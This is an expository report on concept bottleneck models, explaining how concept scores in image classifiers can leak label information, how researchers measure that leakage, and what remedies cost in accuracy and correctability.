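# When expert-defined intermediate representations help oversight of machine-learning models and when they hide leakage

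## What expert-defined intermediate representations are and what leakage means

An expert-defined intermediate representation is a set of quantities, named by domain experts, that a machine-learning model either takes as input or must pass through on the way to its output. Such quantities include relative humidity in a climate model, soil moisture in a river model, and the colour of a bird's wing in a model that identifies species. The target is the quantity the model is built to predict, such as the river's flow or the bird's species. Engineers put named quantities between the raw data and the target partly because scientific knowledge may make a model more accurate, and partly so that people can see how the model reaches an answer and correct it when it goes wrong.

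Most neural networks offer no such view, because they go straight from raw input to target. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiologist using a model to grade knee arthritis from x-rays. She might ask whether a narrow joint space led to a grade, or whether the grade would change if she told the model there was a bone spur. She can't ask either question of a network that maps pixels directly to a grade. She can grade the x-ray herself and compare, but then she has done the model's work. To check the grade with less work, she needs an intermediate output that she can read.

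The radiologist also needs the number to represent what its label says. A number labeled "bone spur" may carry other information about how severe the arthritis is, and a radiologist who trusts the label will then think she understands the model when she doesn't.

### Where expert knowledge enters a model

The simplest place to use an expert-defined representation is the input. A climate modeller can replace the amount of water vapour in the air with relative humidity, which is the vapour present as a share of the most that air at that temperature could hold. A fixed formula computes relative humidity, so its definition is clear, but how the network uses it is as hard to interpret as before.

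Experts can also name the contents of a layer in the middle of the network. Koh and colleagues did this for knee x-rays with ten clinical quantities, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. Each is a concept, meaning a single named quantity in the representation that people can understand. Nobody can write a formula that identifies a bone spur from pixels, so the network has to learn the concept from x-rays that radiologists have annotated. Koh and colleagues say this distinguishes their approach from traditional feature engineering, in which people write the functions by hand. The difference matters for oversight because a learned "bone spur" number, unlike relative humidity, has no formula that fixes its meaning. Its meaning depends on how well training tied it to the annotations and on what other information entered it during training.

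The third place is a fixed equation whose parameters come from a network. Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, built a river-flow model around the rule that the water stored today equals the water stored yesterday, plus what came in, minus what went out. The network takes weather and landscape data and outputs positive numbers. The model rescales these to add up to one and multiplies them by the available water, so the network controls how the water is divided but cannot create or destroy any.

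This is a hybrid model, which joins a neural network to equations from scientific theory. Hybrid models belong to knowledge-guided machine learning, which builds scientific theory into a model's inputs, structure or training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Nearing and colleagues explain why hybrid models are appealing even though neural networks already predicted streamflow better than the traditional hydrological models. They see strong intuitive reasons to think that a model will need some representation of the physical process when conditions move outside the record, as they will under climate change.

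A hybrid model looks readable because its parts have physical names and units, but training does not ensure that their values match the quantities named. Nearing and colleagues fitted their model to streamflow records alone, so its water stores are untrained variables, meaning internal quantities with a physical name that nobody fitted to measurements of the thing named. Suppose ten millimetres of rain fall in a day and four leave by the river. One setting of the network might send the other six into the air, while another sends three into the air and keeps three in the ground. Both match the day's flow exactly. Hydrologists call it equifinality when different internal settings of a model fit the same observations equally well. A longer record will rule out some of the settings, but a good fit to streamflow does not by itself show that the model has the right amount of water in the soil.

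### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues gave the layer of named concepts its standard form, reviving an idea that other researchers had applied to faces and animals in 2009. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder, g, turns an input x into a list of predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). A label predictor, f, then uses that list to predict the target, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and f receives information about the input only through ĉ.

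Each training example needs an input x, the true concepts c and the true target y. For bird identification, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs, each labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and one of 200 species. They compared three ways to train the model's two parts.

In independent training, the parts never meet until the model is in use. Engineers fit g to predict c from x, and separately fit f to predict y from the true concepts. In sequential training, they fit g in the same way, hold it fixed, and then fit f to g's predictions, so that f can adapt to whatever g tends to get wrong. In joint training, they adjust both parts at once to minimise a weighted sum of two errors,

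L(f(g(x)), y) + λ L(g(x), c),

where the first term is the error on the target, the second is the error on the concepts, and the number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. As it approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network with names attached to one of its layers.

Only joint training lets errors on the target change how the model predicts the concepts. This improved accuracy on the bird photographs. Koh and colleagues report that the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model, and 17.5% for a standard network trained without the concepts. On the knee x-rays, the three concept models did about equally well, and slightly better than the standard network.

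The form of the concepts passed to the label predictor also matters. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish soft concepts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, from hard concepts, which are yes-or-no values. For example, a soft "fur" concept can be 0.93 or 0.91, and the label predictor can respond to the difference.

The design's main practical attraction is that it allows intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with the one they consider correct and the output changes accordingly. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she sets that concept to "absent" and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit concerns the model, not the patient. Swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's value for swelling can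 improve the predicted grade even though inducing swelling in a knee would not cause arthritis.

Interventions work only if the model predicts the target from the concepts. A network that predicts concepts and target side by side from the same input can display concepts much as a concept bottleneck model does, but editing a concept would not change its target prediction. Interventions also depend on the predicted concepts agreeing with the true ones. Koh and colleagues estimate this agreement from concept accuracy on held-out examples, but they caution that a model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well if those examples share the quirks of the training data.

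### Leakage, defined

Leakage is information about the target, or about other concepts, that a representation carries beyond its stated meaning. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with an animal classifier that uses the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts cannot distinguish them. But if the concept encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and does the reverse for dogs, the label predictor can infer the species by comparing the two probabilities. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, had already shown in experiments that soft concept scores encode more than the concepts they stand for, even when the encoder was trained without the target.

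A precise definition requires a measure of information. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If A and B are independent, I(A; B) is zero. If B is a fair coin toss and A always reveals the result, I(A; B) is one bit, however complicated the rule connecting them.

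Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this measure to state two kinds of leakage. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it, and Y for the target. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

that is, when the predicted concept holds more information about the target than the true concept does. The comparison is with the true concept and not with zero, because an honest concept ought to be informative. Wing colour really does narrow down the species. Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ): the representation of one concept holds more information about another concept than the true values would justify, as when a "wing colour" number also encodes the shape of the beak.

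### An example with two coins

Let the concept and the target be two independent fair coins, both visible in the input. Knowing whether the concept is present then gives no help with the target. Suppose that a trained encoder produces these scores for the concept:

| Concept | Target | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 1 | 0.9 | present |
| present | 0 | 0.8 | present |
| absent | 1 | 0.2 | absent |
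| absent | 0 | 0.1 | absent |

Rounding always recovers the concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each of the four scores occurs with only one value of the target, so anyone with the table can read the target from the raw score. In the notation above, I(C; Y) = 0 and I(Ĉ; Y) = 1, so the scores leak one bit, which is all the information in the target.

An overseer would have trouble noticing the code, because 0.9 and 0.8 both look like "present, fairly sure" to a person, and the ordinary correlation between score and target is only about 0.14. The label predictor also has to be flexible enough to use the code. The target is 1 for the highest score and for the second lowest, so a predictor that applies a single cut-off to the score gets three cases in four right. Mutual information measures how much information is available in the representation, not how much of it a particular label predictor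 uses.

Joint training favors such a code because it can lower the total loss. With the logarithmic loss common in classification and λ = 1, an encoder with perfect scores of 1 and 0 has no concept loss, but the label predictor can do no better than chance, which gives a target loss of about 0.69 per example. The scores in the table have a concept loss of about 0.16 and allow a target loss near zero. Raising λ to 5 would give these scores a higher total loss than perfect scores, but scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 encode the same bit with a concept loss of only about 0.015. Rounding the scores before they reach the label predictor removes that bit here and returns the model's predictions to chance.

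The coin example is idealised, but Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) tested a close counterpart in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained models on four clusters of points, labelled so that the concept was useless for predicting the target. Their classifier was right about 50% of the time when it used rounded concept scores and about 86% of the time when it used the raw scores.

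Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts add about the target once all the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their errors. For the coins, the result is again one bit, but the two definitions can disagree. Suppose the target is the second of two independent concepts, and the score for the first concept secretly encodes the second. This meets Espinosa Zarlenga's condition for task leakage, but Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero because the true concepts already determine the target. The reverse can happen with a bad encoder. Suppose the target consists of two coins, the concept is the first coin, and the score reveals only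 the second. The predicted and true concepts then each hold one bit about the target, so the inequality does not indicate leakage, while the conditional measure is one bit. Poor concept accuracy would reveal the problem with that model, which is a reason to look at accuracy and leakage together.

### Incomplete concept sets and side channels

In the coin example, the model could do well only by leaking, because its one concept had no bearing on the target. Milder versions of this are common. A concept set is incomplete when it lacks some of the information needed to predict the target. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Formally, the set is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input X still holds information about the target Y once the concepts C are known. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness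 score as the fraction of the available information about the target that the true concepts contain. The score is 1 for a complete set and 0 for the coins.

Engineers with an incomplete set of concepts can restrict the model to those concepts and accept lower accuracy, find more concepts and pay experts to annotate them, or let the missing information through by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage of this last kind is harmless.

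One such route is a side channel, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. The label predictor receives the concepts together with an unnamed summary of the input. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) say that this extra path improves performance where concepts are missing, but that information leaks through it. Koh and colleagues note that it also limits interventions. A person can edit a concept but cannot change it in isolation, because the original evidence for it still reaches the output through the side channel.

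Researchers disagree about how to classify side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga counts them as a route for leakage, while Havasi and colleagues propose one as a remedy. They argue that a separate channel keeps extra information out of the concept scores by giving it somewhere else to go, and that users can average the channel out when they want a prediction based only on the named concepts. The second view has some merit, since anyone who looks at the design can see a side channel, whereas the code in the coin example is invisible unless someone tests for it. But adding a channel doesn't guarantee that the named concepts are free of leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model a spare unnamed unit to absorb a missing concept, information about that concept still turned up in the named ones.

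### Data leakage and proxies for the outcome

The word "leakage" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. It usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan found it in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

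Their taxonomy groups eight types of leakage under three headings. Under the first, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for example by leaving copies of the same record in both. Under the second, the model uses an input it should not have. Under the third, the test data do not come from the population the scientific claim is about. For instance, a study might claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test on further samples from patients already in the training set.

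The first and third headings concern how researchers evaluate a model, but leakage through concepts can happen even when the evaluation is faultless. In the coin example, the model would be just as accurate on new coins, so a clean test set would not reveal that the account of how it reached its answer is misleading.

The second heading is closer to this report's subject. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. The input means what its name suggests, so by the definition above the representation does not leak. But the input is a proxy for the outcome. This information would not yet exist for a new patient, and where it does exist, the prediction is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this heading, because only someone who knows the field can judge whether an input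 is legitimate. This puts a burden on experts who choose a model's inputs, because a scientifically respectable variable can still reveal the outcome.

Kapoor and Narayanan also place a subtler case under the third heading. Models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. They count this as data leakage when the scientific claim covers hospitals that the test data do not represent. A result about one population that fails to hold for another is, in their view, a related but distinct limitation. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

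### What it means to help oversight

In this report, a named representation helps oversight if it makes people better able to predict how the model will behave, find its errors, correct them, and tell when not to trust it. The comparison is with an ordinary opaque model on the same task.

Common measurements cover only part of this. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three for concept-based models: the accuracy of the final prediction, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether the prediction improves as people supply true concept values. The third is directly relevant to correcting the model. Concept accuracy is relevant to finding errors, but the coin model has perfect concept accuracy and a person who reads its concept still cannot tell what it will predict. A radiologist cannot use any of the three, measured on familiar data, to decide whether to believe the model on an x-ray from a new hospital,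 where every concept may have a plausible value and several may be wrong.

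## How concept scores in image classifiers come to carry the label

When Koh and colleagues revived concept bottleneck models, their bird and knee results suggested that a model could use readable concepts without losing accuracy. Accuracy had been the main doubt about these models, because earlier ones had fallen behind ordinary neural networks and many researchers had come to think that readable concepts made a model less accurate. The concept predictions were good too, with about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for a simple linear classifier that predicted the same attributes from a standard network's internal values.

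A leaky model can score well on both counts, as the two-coin example showed, and the bird experiment left room for leakage. In the joint model, an error on one attribute counted only a hundredth as much as an error on the species. Koh and colleagues had also cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. All photographs of a species therefore share the same attribute labels, even those where the wing is hidden, and a network can get "black wings" right just by recognising a crow. The knee labels are safer in this respect, because two x-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels.

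### Concepts that predict too well

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the knee models that each had only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each version with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. A model that relies only on its one concept should do about as well as the oracle.

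The jointly trained models using a single concept did far better than the oracle. On the four-level arthritis grade, the oracle's root-mean-square error was between 0.59 and 0.80 of a level, depending on the concept, while the joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. The tenth concept was one of the least informative, with an oracle error of 0.80, yet the joint model built on it had the smallest error of the ten. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them raised the error only slightly. Models with separately trained parts stayed much closer to the oracle, with errors between 0.56 and 0.79.

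Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, to see which parts of a photograph the models relied on for bird concepts. In photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and none of the three mapping methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Saliency maps are imprecise, and the researchers suspect that existing methods may not suit concept models. But the maps looked much the same for the independently trained model, whose encoder was never trained to predict species. The species-wide labels may explain part of this, because the whole bird is a good guide to an attribute that the labels assign to every member of its species.

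Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only way to get the promised benefits of concept bottleneck models. Sequential training also keeps the target label away from the encoder, but the concept scores can still leak information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with a standard dataset of handwritten digits, from which they removed every four and five, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both were false for every remaining image, so the true concept values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They trained an encoder on these concepts, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its scores. The predictor distinguished odd from even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

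### Why a score holds more than yes or no

A network that answers a yes-or-no question computes how far an image lies from a boundary, and on which side, then converts that distance into a probability. Two images that are both clearly "not a four" can therefore get different scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two scores in the digit experiment correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most (−0.72 and −0.67). That position alone is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores carried a rough description of the image as well as the two answers, and the label predictor used the part of that description that helped it predict the label.

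Each further concept adds another boundary and another distance. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a model with many concepts can be accurate even when the concepts mean nothing. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by the side of a boundary on which an image fell. The raw score for one of these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59% accuracy. The scores for a hundred of them reached 92%, compared with 99% for a network that saw the pixels directly.

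How much information leaks also depends on engineering choices. In another synthetic test, the true values of three concepts predicted the target with 74.5% accuracy, while a label predictor that used the encoder's unbounded scores reached 95.9%. Compressing such scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, because it distorted the information they carried about the input. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn against treating a concept model's accuracy as evidence that its concepts are related to the target.

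Joint training adds to the extra information that separate training leaves in the scores by accident. During joint training, the concept error and the target error each contribute a gradient to the encoder's raw score for a concept. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient from the concept error equals the predicted probability minus the true value. If a concept is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.98, the size of this gradient is only 0.02, and the weight that Koh and colleagues put on the concept error for birds reduces it to 0.0002. Almost any gradient from the target error is then larger, and it can move the score up for some species and down for others while the concept still counts as correctly predicted.

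Leakage can reduce the target error more when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The target was whether at least two were positive, but they gave the model concepts for the signs of only two. When those two signs differ, the target depends on the third number, so a model that knows only the two true signs can be right just 75% of the time. Jointly trained models with a low weight on concept error were right more than 90% of the time.

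The scores for the other two signs carried information about the missing one. Given one case in which the third number was positive and one in which it was negative, either score could rank the pair correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a score without leakage. A complete concept set reduces leakage but does not prevent it. When the model had concepts for all three signs, each score could still correctly rank pairs by the sign of another number about 65% of the time.

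Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, studied these causes across three synthetic data sets, the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor that was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Engineers often choose a linear label predictor, which adds up weighted concepts, because people can read its weights. But if the true relation between concepts and target is more complicated, the encoder can do the missing calculation itself and pass the result along in the scores, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

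Richer representations leak more. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, even when training weighted the concepts heavily. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which the label predictor uses in place of a single score. Their designers meant the extra numbers to carry information about the target, and these models often match the accuracy of an ordinary network. On the bird photographs, they keep almost the same accuracy when engineers remove up to 90% of the concepts, so a birder could probably learn little about their decisions from the attributes that remain.

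### How far rounding helps

If concept scores leak label information through their decimals, the obvious fix is to round them to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues consider a model leakage-free by construction if its encoder and label predictor are trained separately and the encoder passes on only binary values. The label predictor in such a model is trained on the true concepts, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the encoder's scores.

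Rounding gives less protection when the label predictor learns from the encoder's output. Suppose an encoder wrongly reports a hooked beak mostly on one species. Rounding preserves the mistake, and the label predictor can use it to identify that species. Rounding also doesn't make meaningless concepts meaningful. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, yes-or-no values for a hundred random boundaries still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. If those values match the true concept labels, this isn't leakage by the definition given earlier, because the labels themselves contain the information. But a person who read the hundred concept names would still misunderstand the model.

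*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) measures what models lose by using yes-or-no concepts. Park trained both kinds of model end to end using the same image networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object.

| Images | Number of concepts | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with yes-or-no values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 67.5% | 67.3% |
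| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 892 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

A loss of about one percentage point or less is small, but these concept lists are long, and the species-wide bird labels are an especially favourable case. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true values of all 112 bird attributes, and it identified the species every time. With only 22 of the attributes, it was right 84% of the time. On the skin lesions, removing 8 of the 18 concepts lowered the accuracy of the same kind of predictor from 99.9% to 84%.

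These figures set a ceiling on what any remedy can achieve. If the scores contain no information about the target beyond what the true concepts contain, no label predictor can use them to beat the best predictor that sees the true concepts. When a concept set is badly incomplete, removing all the leakage must therefore remove the accuracy that depended on it. In the extreme case, Lockhart and colleagues tested an irrelevant concept, and rounding left the model guessing.

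### Four ways to measure leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted every concept and target correctly. But when the researchers fed true concept values to the two label predictors, one still predicted every target correctly, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second had learned to depend on something in the predicted scores that the true values lacked.

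Their own measure turns the inequality that defines task leakage into a score. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty in the target. It runs from 0, for no extra information, to 1, which the coin example reaches. A companion score does the same for inter-concept leakage. The scores stayed near zero for models with separate training and yes-or-no concepts. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, gave these clean models values as high as those it gave to leaky ones.

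Parisini and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted how much accuracy a model would lose when it received true concepts. Across eight data settings, the correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the shape images. The Oracle Impurity Score predicted the drop in accuracy about as well on some of the synthetic images but had no relation to it on skin lesions.

CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss label information spread over several. Two scores may each look unrelated to the target and still determine it together, as two coins do when the target is whether they match. CTL also does not work for concept embedding models, because they represent each concept as a list of numbers. Estimates of mutual information become more biased as that list grows, which rules out a fair comparison with the concept's single true value.

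The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues considers all the concepts together, so in principle it detects codes of this kind, but its accuracy depends on how well two auxiliary classifiers estimate the uncertainty in the target. When the researchers planted known amounts of leakage in synthetic data, the estimates usually followed the planted amount, most reliably with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates, although information cannot be negative. The researchers have not yet tried the measure on real images, where the true amount of leakage is unknown.

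In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the target, starting with the weakest, which should be least useful. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the weakest concept and another on the model's scores for it, then compare how well the two predict the target. They repeat this for the two weakest concepts, the three weakest and so on, and average the gaps in favour of the model's scores. The result ranges from 0, when the scores never beat the true values, to a maximum of 1.

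They applied this test to an ordinary concept bottleneck model and to four models that replace human annotations with the output of vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together.

| Model | Source of the concept labels | Shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | existing annotations | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | similarity of image and text | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
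| Label-free | similarity of image and text | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Naïve | yes-or-no answers from a chatbot | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On the celebrity faces, the models had to predict whether a person was labelled male or female from 39 other attributes. In the ordinary model, "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most. People with hair are all "not bald", so that label can't separate the men among them from the women, but their raw scores for baldness can still differ. If the score tends to be slightly higher for men, the label predictor can use that difference even though the screen shows "not bald" for all of them.

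The near-zero leakage scores for birds are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. On Debole and colleagues' measure of concept accuracy, the label-free model scored 0.25 on the birds and the ordinary model 0.91, yet they scored almost the same at naming the species (0.68 and 0.69). A model that gets the attributes so wrong is very unlikely to be identifying birds by them. The test counts leakage only when the model's scores predict the species better than the true concepts do, and the true concepts already predict it so well that there is little room to beat them. A linear classifier can also miss information encoded in more complicated ways, as Debole and colleagues acknowledge.

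In a more drastic test, Park gives each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, then retrains the model from the start. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer carry information about the image or the target. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

With shuffled labels, the model with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1%, as did Park's own design. A third design, which draws the concepts from a joint probability distribution, reached 5%. The label-free model scored 65%, almost the same as with correct labels. Its concept layer passes on hundreds of continuous numbers, and the experiment with random boundaries suggests why these can identify an object even when their names are wrong. Park reports no shuffled-label result for the ordinary jointly trained model with raw scores, the one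 Margeloiu and colleagues had found leaking.

The shuffled-label test needs no elaborate estimate of information, and its result is easy to understand. But it tests a training procedure, since the retrained model differs from the one in use. It also cannot detect an encoder that infers the label first and then derives the concept from it. With correct labels, a network may learn to recognise crows and predict black wings for all of them. Shuffling removes the connection between crows and black wings, so the retrained network cannot learn this shortcut and passes the test.

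The other three measures also have trouble with such an encoder. They compare how much information a score contains with how much the true concept label contains. If every crow is labeled "black wings", a score that only repeats the species is exactly as informative as it should be. Only a check of where the score comes from, such as a saliency map or a test on a photograph with the wing covered, might expose the problem.

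### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to reduce leakage is to give the concepts more weight in joint training. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as the weight rose but levelled off above zero. At very high weights, only three of five training runs on one synthetic data set still reached 90% accuracy on the target, and on another the leakage rose again. The useful range of weights depends on the kind of model, so engineers have to measure leakage to find it.

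Independent training, which Margeloiu and colleagues favoured, cost Koh and colleagues about four percentage points on the birds and very little on the knees.

Another method, concept whitening, tries to keep concepts from overlapping by forcing the internal directions that stand for them to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on digits with the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2", leaving out "is a 3". The model passed the method's own purity checks, yet they could predict any of the three concepts from any of its directions. Two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. The purity checks also reduced each concept's detailed representation to a single number, while the label predictor received the full representation.

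Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that such failures share a cause. Standard training rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add this penalty using the information bottleneck, the idea that a representation should keep what is relevant to a chosen quantity and discard the rest. For each score, that quantity is its concept, so the score should ideally add no information about the image once the concept's value is known. In the coin example, the penalty would push the scores 0.9 and 0.8 together, because both mean "present" and only the hidden coin separates them.

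Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a deep network, so Almudévar and colleagues add an approximation of it to the training loss. This penalty addresses the cause more directly than decorrelation does, and it does not require rounding. But an incomplete concept set still limits accuracy. The better the penalty works, the closer the model's accuracy must come to what the true concepts allow.

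For that reason, both Parisini and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues recommend examining the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues suggest training several label predictors on the true concepts before building anything else. If even the most flexible predictor does poorly and no further annotations are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept model. Mahinpei and colleagues would use leakage to look for problems in the concept list. If raw scores predict the target much better than yes-or-no values do, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse, and experts may be able to split a concept into more useful ones. This takes expert time, and automatic annotators are not consistently good substitutes. In tests by Debole and colleagues, the best annotator got more than 90% precision and recall on bird attributes, but none got much above 30% precision on simple synthetic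 shapes.

Park tries to recover accuracy while keeping yes-or-no concepts. The model sorts images into up to 200 unnamed groups, each with a typical combination of concepts, such as the all-black plumage that blackbirds share with crows. It then uses an image's likely groups to improve its prediction of every concept. It reached 72.4% accuracy on the birds, compared with 67.5% for the model that passes on probabilities, and was also slightly more accurate on both CIFAR collections. In a timing test with ten groups, a training step took roughly two to three times as long as for the simpler yes-or-no model.

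Park's design gets this accuracy by using evidence for one concept to adjust the predictions for others. A black crown usually comes with a black throat, so evidence for the crown raises the predicted probability of the throat. This is statistically sensible, and it made the concept predictions more accurate on average. But a birder who reads "black throat" may assume that the model detected one in the picture, when it may have inferred the throat from the crown. The inference is most likely to be wrong for unusual birds, which are also the ones for which the birder most needs an accurate report of what is in the picture.

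## Does leakage stop people from correcting a model?

A birder who sees "black throat" on the screen and a white throat in the photograph can correct the concept's score. If that score is leaky, her correction may also change information unrelated to throats. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much this matters.

Espinosa Zarlenga groups the usual criticisms of leakage into three kinds. The first is that leakage undermines interventions, because a person who overwrites a score also overwrites the extra information in it. The second is that it makes models less interpretable, because someone who reads the concept values can no longer work out how the model got from them to its answer. The third is that it is unsafe, because leaked information may cause the model to make errors on unfamiliar data or may reflect accidental patterns in the training set.

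### Overwriting a hidden code

In the two-coin model, a correction can make the prediction wrong even when the model had the concept right. Suppose a person sees a score of 0.8, which the model gives when the concept is present and the target is 0. She enters a 1 to confirm that the concept is present. The nearest score in the training data is 0.9, so the label predictor will probably change its answer from 0 to 1, which is wrong. If people confirmed every concept this way, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

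Almudévar and colleagues saw a milder version of this on real images. The error of standard concept bottleneck models sometimes rose when the researchers corrected several concepts. Their own models, which penalise extra information in each score, improved more reliably. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well. This is consistent with leakage causing the differences elsewhere.

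The same experiments show that removing leakage can lower accuracy. On synthetic images whose named concepts predicted the target poorly, the strongest penalty cut accuracy from 100% to 30%. On the bird data, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. He trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with separately trained parts, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that also had a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. He sees little reason to choose the model that leaks less if people can correct the more accurate one just as well.

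He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, has a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. R stands for all the remainders together. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The remainders must hold all the information about the target that is in the image but not in the true concepts. In the reptile classifier that has no concept for scales, they would hold the visual evidence of scales.

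The other condition is localisation:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where −i means every concept except i. The right-hand side is what the true value of concept i adds about the target for someone who already has the other concepts. Localisation requires the correctable part to add the same amount. If the remainder held a second copy of "four legs", the correctable part would add too little, and a person who corrected it would leave the other copy in place.

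To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = the average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation after someone has set every concept to its true value, so the term measures the errors that remain when all the concepts are right. With logarithmic loss, and assuming localised corrections and a flexible enough label predictor, its lowest possible value is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower this minimum only by putting more of the information about Y that the concepts lack into the remainders, where corrections will not erase it.

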